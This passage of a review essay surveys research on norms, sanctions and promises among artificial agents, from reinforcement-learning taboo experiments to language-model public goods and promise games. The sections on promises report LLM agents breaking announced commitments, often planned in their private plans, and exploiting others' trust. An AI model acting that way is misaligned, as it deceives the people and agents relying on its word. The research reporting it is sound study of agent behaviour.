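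Agents can also fire a beam at each other, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. The first of the three conditions has no taboo, the second makes the poisonous berry taboo, and the third also makes a harmless berry taboo. Eating a taboo berry marks the eater with a colour that only other agents can see. An agent that hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

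A taboo helps because the fine comes much sooner than the effects of the poison. Eating a taboo berry earns 4 points and a fine takes 35, so the berry stops being worth eating once the chance of a fine exceeds about 11 per cent. Agents can therefore learn to avoid the poisonous berry without discovering that it is poisonous. Similarly, some groups in Latin America add ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents a serious disease, but people generally say only that adding it is their tradition.

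Agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with a taboo first learned not to fire at unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and began to avoid taboo berries only after punishment had become reliable. With the second taboo, agents ate more taboo berries early on and punished each other more, but they then improved faster and ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though they had twice as many kinds to avoid.

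The team's 2022 article, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, attributes this to a difference between learning to enforce and learning to comply. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, whereas an agent has to learn to avoid each colour separately. The silly taboo therefore gives agents more practice at enforcement, and better enforcement makes it easier to learn every taboo, including the useful one. More poisonous berries would provide the same practice but do more harm.

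The extra taboo also has a drawback, since each successful punishment leaves the group 20 points worse off overall. Köster and colleagues divided training in the 2020 experiments into ten equal periods, and the extra taboo clearly raised the group's total reward only in the third and fourth. A more lasting benefit was more accurate punishment. Some populations with only the useful taboo went back to firing at unmarked agents, while those with both taboos did not. The extra taboo tended to help more when there were more agents, more colours or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though the pattern was uneven.

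These results are little help in judging whether agents would enforce a silly rule in the first place. The environment gives them 15 points for each successful punishment, so nobody gains by leaving the job to others, and the taboos are fixed in advance. The agents gain practice, which would be useful even if they already knew exactly how willing everyone else was to punish. This benefit is separate from the one in the 2018 model, where every punisher is competent from the start and silly rules only help members count the punishers.

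### Learning what the group punishes

Köster and colleagues' agents could see a mark on anyone who had broken a taboo. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents see no such mark and have to learn what the group disapproves of from its past punishments. Each agent trains a classifier, a small neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what another agent has been doing. The agent receives a reward for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval and loses twice as much for punishing when it doesn't. This built-in reward for punishing as the group does removes much of the incentive to free-ride on others' punishing.

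In one of their games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster when it covers more of the field, so everyone benefits if all agents plant the same one. But half of them prefer red and half prefer green, and planting leaves less time to eat. Groups with classifiers usually ended up with more than half the field in one colour, and earned more than ordinary learners even after subtracting fines. They punished about as often as the ordinary learners, so the gain came from punishing different behaviour.

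Some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't plant at all, the classifiers learn this pattern and then reward everyone for continuing it. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It is one way a group can reach the kind of poor but stable norm that Boyd and Richerson described.

In a second game, agents learned more when they could see every sanction in the group than when they saw only those near them. They also had to stop updating their classifiers after a while, because when the classifiers kept learning, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. This is possibly because agents forgot how to judge behaviour that punishment had already eliminated. Axelrod's agents had a related problem, since nothing kept them punishing when there were too few defections.

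Agents can also infer norms without seeing any punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), each agent assumes that the others share a set of norms and infers which norms best explain their behaviour. Suppose an agent starts with a 5 per cent belief that taking apples from another's territory is forbidden, and expects others to pass up such apples 90 per cent of the time if it is forbidden and 20 per cent if it is not. Each time someone passes them up, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 4.5, so the agent's belief passes 95 per cent after four such observations.

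With this method, a newcomer watching three experienced agents learned most of their five norms within 300 steps, whereas reinforcement learners may need millions. The method was less successful with a farmer's duty to pay whoever cleaned the river. Farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

By the end, the newcomer had found 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it believed in were real. Some of the false norms were logically overlapping versions of real rules, and others came from coincidence. For example, agents cleaned the river regularly, so nobody ever moved about while it was very dirty, and the newcomer inferred that moving about at such times was forbidden.

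Mistakes like these can become real norms. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put together three learners that started with no norms, the learners tried out possible rules, took each other's behaviour as evidence of norms, and converged on a shared set. Many of these rules were silly. The learners kept following them without anyone enforcing them, because they were built to dislike breaking any norm they believed in.

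### Newcomers built on language models

Language models' training data covers many human norms, so a test of how well they learn a norm needs one that is new to them. For *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 arbitrary norms for a small community of language-model agents that debate difficult multiple-choice questions.

| What the norm requires | Number of norms | Examples |
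| --- | --- | --- |
| Including a symbol or emoji | 17 | A check mark, a musical note, a light bulb |
| Using an ordinary word a certain number of times | 8 | "true" exactly twice, "AI" at least three times |
| Keeping to a length or layout | 4 | Under 30 words, exactly three paragraphs |
| Including a set phrase or type of remark | 9 | Starting with "Great question!", ending with a farewell |
| Using an invented word | 10 | Starting with "gramblix", writing "drendal" for "and" |

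Two GPT-5 Nano agents know the norm and follow it. The newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, and answers better when it can read the others' reasoning. If its message follows the norm, the others share their answers. Otherwise they reply only "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first and later takes part.

A newcomer that could look back at only its last ten debates failed to learn the norms, and its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also largely failed to follow the norms in this set-up. This was partly because the instructions never mentioned a rule and only encouraged the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart a discussion if the others wouldn't engage. A person met with repeated silence might suspect a hidden rule, but these models apparently seldom did.

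Wynn and colleagues then gave the newcomer a "normative module", a second model that rewrites the newcomer's messages before they are sent. They tried four designs. The first only edits each message to match past conversations. The second writes down a rule and then applies it. The third compares the newcomer's refused messages with those of the established members, and the fourth also tries to infer what each member believes the rule to be.

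The modules helped a great deal, but the results depended heavily on the model inside them. Messages followed the norm 69 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 36 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 35 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. The simplest design, which edits messages without stating a rule, did best overall, at 61 per cent.

Newcomers may have understood some of the norms they failed to follow. They followed norms that required one small insertion 61 per cent of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17 per cent of the time. Language models often find exact counts difficult even when they know the rule. One module's editing prompt also specified plain text with no special characters, which conflicts with any norm that requires an emoji. With Qwen3 8B, that module followed a norm requiring an asterisk-like star 79 per cent of the time but never followed one requiring a star emoji.

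### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues also gave individual members habits that had nothing to do with the norm. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but members also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The newcomer's module treated all four as required in every message. Modules that followed the norm better also copied more of these habits, though those that took refusals into account copied somewhat fewer.

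Copying everything is a reasonable strategy in this experiment because a message with a lightning bolt and three unnecessary extras still gets a reply. The newcomer could find out which features matter by dropping one, but it would risk losing the others' help. It could also rule out any habit that only one member has, since if that habit were a rule, the community would have refused to talk to the members who lack it. But the simplest module had instructions to match the patterns in past conversations, so its copying shows little more than that it followed them.

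A further experiment limited messages to 200 words. Some members had long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, so copying them left less room for the rest of the message. The newcomer and its module both knew about the limit. In comparable studies, children copy fewer useless actions when copying has a drawback, but here both accuracy and norm-following fell sharply in nearly every version. With Gemma 4 31B, each fell by more than half. The falls were largest where models had copied most before, so Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying.

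*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated café, shop or other setting where six to ten agents follow one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as a particular way of queuing. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red cross that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks there without breaking the norm. Stronger models do better at this when sanctions are easier to see.

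| Newcomer | Tasks completed without a violation |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm in advance | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each of 25 norms | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was working out what the norm was. Li and colleagues also gave the other agents an irrelevant habit in the eight settings where this model had been perfect. The model remained perfect in six and never mistook the habit for the norm. This suggests that Wynn and colleagues' result doesn't hold for every model and setting. But this test was easier, because the model had already mastered these norms and could see that the habit never earned a red cross.

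The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, believed it had to keep its distance from agents of another group. It saw others ignore this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but revised this belief only after it was penalised itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on a mixture of that and their own experience. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success rate on new norms from 0 to 13.7 per cent at best, but the model still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

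### Legible to whom?

In the language-model experiments, the community always enforces its norm and the newcomer has to discover what it is, whereas the agents in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2018 model know every rule from the start and try to learn how many others will enforce them. The language models' failures don't refute the claim that silly rules help members judge how reliable enforcement is, because none of these experiments tests whether a language model could make that judgement about rules it already knows.

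They do suggest that silly rules help insiders more than newcomers. Someone who doesn't know the dress code can't tell whether the group is enforcing it. More rules also make a refusal harder to interpret. If a community had five hidden norms and refused anyone who broke even one, a newcomer who had worked out four of them would get the same silence as one who had worked out none. The extra evidence is also of limited use to an agent that learns mainly from its own violations, because it is penalized each time it learns something. Publishing the rules would remove most of this difficulty, judging by how well GPT-5.6 Sol did once it knew the norm.

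According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI system that learns the rules but can't tell silly ones from important ones may make two other mistakes. It may expect dress codes to vary as little from place to place as speeding rules do. When it can't follow every rule, it may give up a safety rule as readily as a dress code.

Distinguishing silly rules from important ones could cause trouble too, if AI agents then stopped enforcing the silly ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask how this would affect people's confidence in the group, and their model suggests that confidence could fall. Suppose that a fifth of a group's members are AI agents that enforce only important rules, and that 60 per cent of the human members enforce every rule. A victim of an important violation then has a 68 per cent chance of meeting a bystander who will act, compared with 60 per cent if all the members were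 human. But if nine interactions in ten involve silly rules, members see a willing enforcer only 50 per cent of the time. Members who count every interaction equally would therefore see no reason to stay, even though the AI agents have made the group safer.

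## How language-model agents respond to sanctions and promises

That example assumes that its AI agents enforce important rules. To find out what such agents actually do, researchers have language models play social dilemmas, usually with copies of themselves. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes combined repeated interaction with selection between generations and saw various social norms emerge. In the same year Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, in which agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. Smaller models consistently used the resource up, though groups did better when the prompt explained what would happen if everyone took too much. GovSim's agents could not give up some of their own gains to penalise each other. Later experiments have added fines, rewards, managers and votes.

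### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues had run with people. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, again with 20 tokens each and a pool that was multiplied by 1.6. In each round, every agent joined either a group with sanctions or a group without them, and contributed to that group's pool. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or fining each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the target one token, and each token spent on a fine took away three. The prompts explained the rules but set no goal.

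Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and nobody fines anyone, and 40 if nobody contributes. Only fines destroy tokens, so the last column of the table is calculated from the reported contributions and payoffs.

| Model | Average contribution | Rounds in the sanctioning group | Choices to contribute 5 or less | Tokens lost to fines, per agent and round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
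| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 11 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 2 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 3 |

The first four models, which have no special training in reasoning, all built up high contributions. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's contributions collapsed, o3-mini at low and medium effort kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between contributing and free-riding.

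Llama's contributions matched those of the people in Gürerk's experiment, who contributed 18.3 tokens on average. But the people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more than it punished. Fines could still greatly reduce earnings. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini earned only 37 tokens a round, less than if nobody had ever contributed.

To explain the free-riding, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' stated reasons. Agents in cooperative groups appealed to the common good far more often, while agents in collapsing groups more often mentioned equilibrium strategies and the gains from free-riding. In a group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct if the group has at least two members.

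Whether reasoning itself caused the free-riding is less clear. The reasoning models also differed from the others in their training, and the two lower-effort versions of o3-mini rarely free-rode. Average contributions from o3-mini rose with reasoning effort, although the high-effort version, like o1-preview, was run only once. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

### When fines lower contributions

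In the next experiment, adding fines slightly reduced cooperation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, play Herrmann and colleagues' ten-round public goods game. Teo also described the same sanction to some of the models in four different ways. The table shows average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens.

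| Model size | No sanctions | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | – | – | – |
| 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | – | – | – |
| 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

With the "deduction" wording, sanctions lowered the agents' final contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. In the human experiments, sanctions raised contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. The contrast is real but a little unfair, because the agents were already giving 8 to 16 tokens without sanctions, so none of the agent groups had room to rise by as much as people did.

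Teo found no consistent order among the labels. The harshest, "punishment", produced the highest contributions at three of the four model sizes. Teo concludes that sanctions lower cooperation because of their economic cost, not the connotations of the word. But the experiment never varied that cost, and the wording clearly mattered. For the 14B model, changing the label moved contributions by almost 5 tokens, more than twice the effect of introducing deductions.

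The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models fined high contributors more, while the 32B model tended to fine low contributors. People who punish cooperators are often taking revenge, but the fines an agent gave in one round had almost no relation to those it had received in the round before. Teo treats the targeting result as provisional because it changed with model size and the wording. The program that read the agents' answers recorded unreadable ones as zero, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded.

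Teo's title refers to a theory of how many steps ahead people think. In a game that illustrates it, everyone in a group guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A level-0 player guesses without strategy, say 50. A level-1 player assumes the others are at level 0 and guesses 33, a level-2 player guesses 22, and so on. People spread out over several levels, whereas each Qwen model concentrated on one or two numbers. Teo calls the models static because they seem to pick a level for each type of game and keep to it.

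In the public goods game without sanctions, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the agents' rose slightly at every model size. When told what others would give, the 32B model gave about half a token more for each extra token they gave, much like a human matcher. It also contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But experience in the game barely changed its behaviour, and announcing the final round seldom did either. Larger models may differ, since Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso in which frontier models defected in the last round.

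*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a similar reversal in some other small models. Bin Tareaf tested 12 open models with at most 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families plus a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Fines lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on fines.

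Bin Tareaf takes this to mean that agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that most agents already contributed a lot without fines. Eight of 11 models were contributing at least 78 per cent of their tokens by the last round. Fines help people by preventing a decline in contributions that most of these agents didn't show, so fines could raise the agents' contributions only a little but could lower them a lot.

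Fines don't always backfire. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), a model punished low contributions, and the group then contributed more and kept doing so without further punishment.

### Giving one agent the power to punish

A manager can decide whether to punish so that the other agents don't have to. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Seyedin, Yun and colleagues had groups of five agents play a 20-round public goods game. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. In some versions, one agent acted as manager and could see what each of the others gave and spend tokens to fine or reward them.

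Seyedin and colleagues report that a manager got free-riders to cooperate. Grok contributed something in 16 per cent of cases when it had neither a manager nor a way to talk, and in all cases under a manager. Qwen's rate rose from 0 to between 56 and 76 per cent. But the groups with managers could also talk, and talk alone had nearly the same effect, bringing Grok to 95 per cent and Qwen to 62 per cent.

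Mixed groups give a cleaner test of the manager's effect, because agents could talk with or without one. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, and by only half a point in the one that didn't. Grok and Qwen agents drifted towards contributing nothing when they shared a group without a manager, but four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing without one. Enforcement therefore seems to matter most when a group has more than one likely free-rider.

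These cooperation rates call for caution because any contribution above zero counts as cooperation, so Claude scored 100 per cent while giving only half its tokens. The results also varied a lot between experiments. With no manager and no communication, Gemini cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another that appears to have used the same rules.

### Norms without a payoff table

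All these agents knew exactly how their choices affected their earnings. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAMAS 2026) tests agents without this information. They fish in a shared lake and have to learn from experience how much they can safely take.

After fishing leaves a stock R in a lake that can hold K, the stock grows by r × R × (1 − R/K). Growth is greatest when the lake is half full, at rK/4 per round. The agents can therefore take at most 5 per cent of the lake's capacity per round in the harsh version (r = 0.2) and 15 per cent in the rich one (r = 0.6) without running down the stock.

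Each agent starts with a short altruistic or selfish belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". A round then has four steps:

1. Agents decide how hard to fish.
2. They see what a few others did and may pay to punish one of them.
3. They learn how well others are doing and may imitate them.
4. Each proposes a norm in plain language, and the group votes on which to adopt.

A run ends when the stock falls too low, when any agent starves, or after 50 rounds. Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In the harsh lake, these three lasted longer when they started with altruistic beliefs, while smaller models collapsed early whatever beliefs they started with. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so reasoning doesn't always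 harm cooperation. The incentives here differ, though, because even a selfish agent needs the lake to survive.

Voting helped more than imitation. In tests with three of the models, groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither mechanism, 17.6 with imitation only and 27.1 with voting only. Groups that started with selfish beliefs sometimes did better with voting alone than with both, perhaps because agents imitated successful overfishers.

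Gupta and colleagues showed that cooperation fades when punishment stops, but only in a simulation with simple rule-based agents. Their language-model agents could always punish, so nobody knows how they would have fared without it. Their results therefore don't establish the punishment part of their claim that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation across different language models.

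### Do agents keep free promises?

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues told an agent what it and the other players had announced in a one-shot game, then asked what it would do. They tested nine models in six games: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen3. On average, agents broke their promise in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, and the rate ranged from 29 per cent for the smaller Qwen3 to 68 per cent for Gemini.

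These figures should be compared with the rate for an agent that ignores its own announcements. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six, and the scenarios cover every possible announcement. If they cover them evenly, such an agent would break its announcement half the time in the two-action games and five sixths of the time in the six-action games, or about 66.7 per cent overall. GPT-5 mini had exactly that rate. The average of 56.6 per cent therefore suggests that promises influenced the models only a little.

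When the agents could gain by breaking a promise without hurting the group, they did so 73 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent when the gain came at the group's expense. In most cases where an agent broke a promise, its written reasoning showed no sign that it had noticed. But the experimenters had made the promises on the agents' behalf and told the agents to maximise their payout. Many people in that position might not have felt bound either.

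In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let agents make their own promises over ten rounds. Five agents each wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, which are newer than those in most of these studies but older than some in *NormGym*. Agents were again instructed to maximise their outcome. The table shows how often agents broke their promises in three of the six games when all five ran on the same model.

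| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | Nearly always in round 1, 1% by round 9 | Nearly always in round 1, 8% by round 10 | 83–91% throughout |
| Diner's dilemma | 90–100% throughout | 100% in round 1, 12–28% from round 3 | 98% on average |
| Weakest link | 57% in round 1, 11% by round 10 | Never | 72% in round 1, 10% by round 10 |

In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. An agent gains nothing by persuading others to try harder than it will itself, so it has no reason to lie. The theory of cheap talk would predict the high rate of honesty in this game.

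In the diner's dilemma, five diners split a bill. Each earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but anyone who switches alone from cheap to expensive adds 3.8 to their own payoff. Whether agents kept their promises in this game was a poor guide to whether they cooperated. Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they broke their word almost every time and earned nearly 3 each. When Claude and GPT played together, most agents at first promised the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were still ordering the expensive dish but announcing it truthfully. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale.

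A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 a round, compared with 2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, compared with 2.62. The gap lasted all ten rounds. These payoffs are consistent with the others always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one about 30 per cent of the time with GPT and 50 per cent with Claude. Llama seems to have earned less because it treated announcements as commitments, while the other models treated them as non-binding.

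Agents that broke a promise had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most broken promises, more than 90 per cent of the breaches already appeared in the agents' private plans. Promises were more reliable in Seyedin and colleagues' groups, where most models rarely broke them. The exception was Qwen Plus, whose contributions did not match its promises a third of the time when all messages were public.

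None of these experiments charged agents for making a promise. They show that free promises can be unreliable, but they don't show that charging AI agents for promises would make them more honest.

### Do the evolutionary models apply?

The models in earlier sections do not apply directly to AI groups, because each of their assumptions holds only partly. They assume that agents pursue payoffs, that successful strategies spread, that agents vary independently, and that a game's wording and how well known it is make no difference.

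Bin Tareaf tested whether models pursue payoffs with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. He changed the rules so that rejecting paid 40 points instead of nothing, which made it best to refuse any offer below 40. Only the small version of DeepSeek-R1 used that cutoff. Qwen3-8B accepted even 10 points. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is roughly people's cutoff in the ordinary game. Stronger models seem to follow payoffs more closely, as GPT-5.2 did in the diner's dilemma. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models noticed within a few rounds when an opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma changed strategy, and that they adapted, though less well than people.

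The assumption that successful strategies spread has the least support, because most of these experiments include no selection. The agents' habits come from training on human text and later training to follow instructions, which raised first-round contributions in Teo's study. Selection could happen outside the game if companies copied the prompts and models that earned them the most. The evolutionary results would then be more relevant, but selection would act on versions of models and prompts, and a company's profit may differ from the payoffs in any particular game.

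Shared weights undermine the assumption that agents vary independently. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variation found that simulated agents varied less than people. Evolutionary models often depend on rare newcomers, such as a few punishers who must reach 9 per cent of the population before they can spread. A developer could pass that threshold immediately by making every copy a punisher, and could reverse the change just as quickly with the next update.

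Five GPT-5.2 agents playing the diner's dilemma all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 each. They would have earned 3 each if they had all ordered the cheap dish, as one might expect identical copies to do, since each could reason that the others will choose as it does.

The effect of wording varied widely. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less often, but only eight of 71 comparisons of this kind showed a clear effect. Changes that added content, such as a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, had a clear effect in 56 of 111 comparisons. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues still found their main contrast when the prompt told the game as a story, with Llama cooperating and o1-mini defecting.

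### Reasoning or remembering?

Many of these games also appear in language models' training data. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) argues that tests on famous games overstate strategic skill because the solutions appear there so often. On newly generated two-by-two games, showing a model solved examples cut its success rate from 34 to 10 per cent. Bin Tareaf found a more direct sign of memory by changing the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating was always the better choice. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, as if it were still playing the textbook game.

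*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason. In its tournaments, models adapted to unfamiliar opponents and explained their moves by citing what they had observed. This is good evidence that they do more than recite strategies from memory, but they could still be remembering the standard strategies and reasoning about which one to use.

Changing a game's payoffs, as Bin Tareaf did, is a better test of whether a model is reasoning or remembering than disguising the game. When the payoffs change, memory and reasoning lead to different moves. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models often recognised disguised versions of games such as tic-tac-toe from the rules alone. They also played about as well as before, which the paper attributes to reasoning, but a model that recognises a game can also use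 what it remembers about it.

The same dispute arose over a study in which Ashery and colleagues reported that groups of language models develop shared conventions. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that such results look the same as what models would produce by repeating experiments from their training data, and Ashery and colleagues published a reply. Bin Tareaf later tested a similar game, in which 24 agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name from a list of ten. Several models agreed on the first name on the list from the first meeting, which looked like memory. When each agent saw the list in a different order, seven of eight models still settled on a name every time, but most took 1.5 to 2.6 times longer. This partly supports both sides, because the agents shared a preference for certain names but also negotiated.

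Bin Tareaf cites *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) among the reviews that regard validation as the central unresolved problem of these simulations. His own tests support this view, since eight of 11 models matched people's contributions in the first round of the public goods game but none did in the last. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes one proposed remedy, which is to check that a simulation reproduces known experiments before using it to make new predictions.

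A mismatch with people is a serious flaw when researchers use agents as stand-ins for them. It matters less when the aim is to predict how AI systems will treat each other, since the agents are then the subject of the study. For that aim, the result needs to hold for the models in use, with the prompts and partners they will have. Llama did well in the diner's dilemma with its own copies but badly with Claude, so even a thorough test of one model can lead to wrong predictions about a mixed group.

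## Signals and enforcement in the design of AI groups

People can choose the rules under which AI agents interact even if they can't predict how a mixed group will behave. The signalling models suggest requiring a costly signal for entry, but most such signals don't distinguish trustworthy software agents from untrustworthy ones. If a group requires newcomers to spend computing time on a useless calculation, a compliant agent and a copy instructed to cheat will use the same amount on the same hardware. Completing the calculation therefore shows that an agent's operator can afford the computing time, but not what the agent intends to do. As with the badge in the public goods game, requiring a longer calculation would drive out the honest agent first, because the cheat has more to gain.

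A deposit works better, because the agent gets it back unless the group decides it broke the rules. Suppose a violation gains an agent 10 and the group catches a quarter of violators. A violator then loses a quarter of the deposit on average, so the deposit must exceed 40 to make violations unprofitable. An honest agent loses its deposit only if the group makes a mistake. If the group wrongly takes the deposits of 2 per cent of honest agents, a deposit of 40 costs each honest agent 0.8 on average.

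Mistakes also weaken the deterrent a little, since keeping the rules no longer guarantees the money back. If the group catches a share d of violators and wrongly penalises a share e of honest agents, a deposit D deters a violation that gains G when

(d − e)D > G.

In the example, D must exceed 10/0.23, or about 43.5, and mistakes cost an honest agent 0.87. If the group caught half of all violators, D would need to exceed only about 20.8, and mistakes would cost an honest agent 0.42. Better detection therefore reduces both the required deposit and the amount honest agents lose to mistakes.

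This assumes that agents respond to losses, which language models do unevenly. A deposit may mainly influence the operator, who owns the money and can choose a different model or prompt.

### The cost of tying up money

Honest agents also lose what they could have earned with the money in the meantime. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles other people's money. A better reputation brings in more business, which makes honesty more profitable but also gives the agent more to steal.

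Suppose an agent earns a fee of 6 per cent of the money it handles in each period and could steal 70 per cent of that money. This example ignores changes in its reputation and anything it could earn after a theft. If the agent values each period's income 10 per cent less than the previous period's, all its future fees are worth 0.06/0.1, or 60 per cent of the money, so it steals. If it discounts by only 5 per cent, the fees are worth 120 per cent of the money, so it stays honest.

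A deposit equal to a share k of the money reduces the gain from theft to 0.7 − k. If tying up money costs 3 per cent per period, the impatient agent's fees are worth (0.06 − 0.03k)/0.1. Honesty is then worth more than theft once k is above a seventh, so a fairly small deposit is enough.

Deposits help less when agents are patient and capital is expensive. With a discount of 5 per cent and a capital cost of 7.5 per cent, each extra unit of deposit lowers the value of theft by 1 but the value of honesty by 1.5. Gatta and colleagues show that honest agents still don't become thieves as long as the fee exceeds the cost of capital, because busy agents then have reason to be honest anyway. They leave open what happens when a deposit is so large that it uses up the whole fee. Their results come from mathematics and numerical solutions, not from tests on agents.

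### Agents that can start again under a new name

A good reputation can also serve as a deposit, since an agent that misbehaves loses it. But the loss means little to an agent that can return under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem among people on the internet. In its model, randomly paired strangers play a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a lone defector earns 2 while the other player loses 1. If everyone trusts newcomers, a player can defect, change names and defect again.

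Veterans can deter players from cheating and returning under new names by defecting against newcomers, who must accept this treatment before anyone trusts them. This penalizes innocent newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does much better. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

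An entry fee would let veterans trust newcomers, but it can keep out people it isn't meant to exclude. Suppose a fee of 100 hurts a poor player as much as losing 100 points in the game, and a rich player as much as losing 1. Each defection gains 1 point, so the fee must be above 100 to stop the rich player from defecting and rejoining. The poor player expects to earn only about 10 points before leaving, so he never joins.

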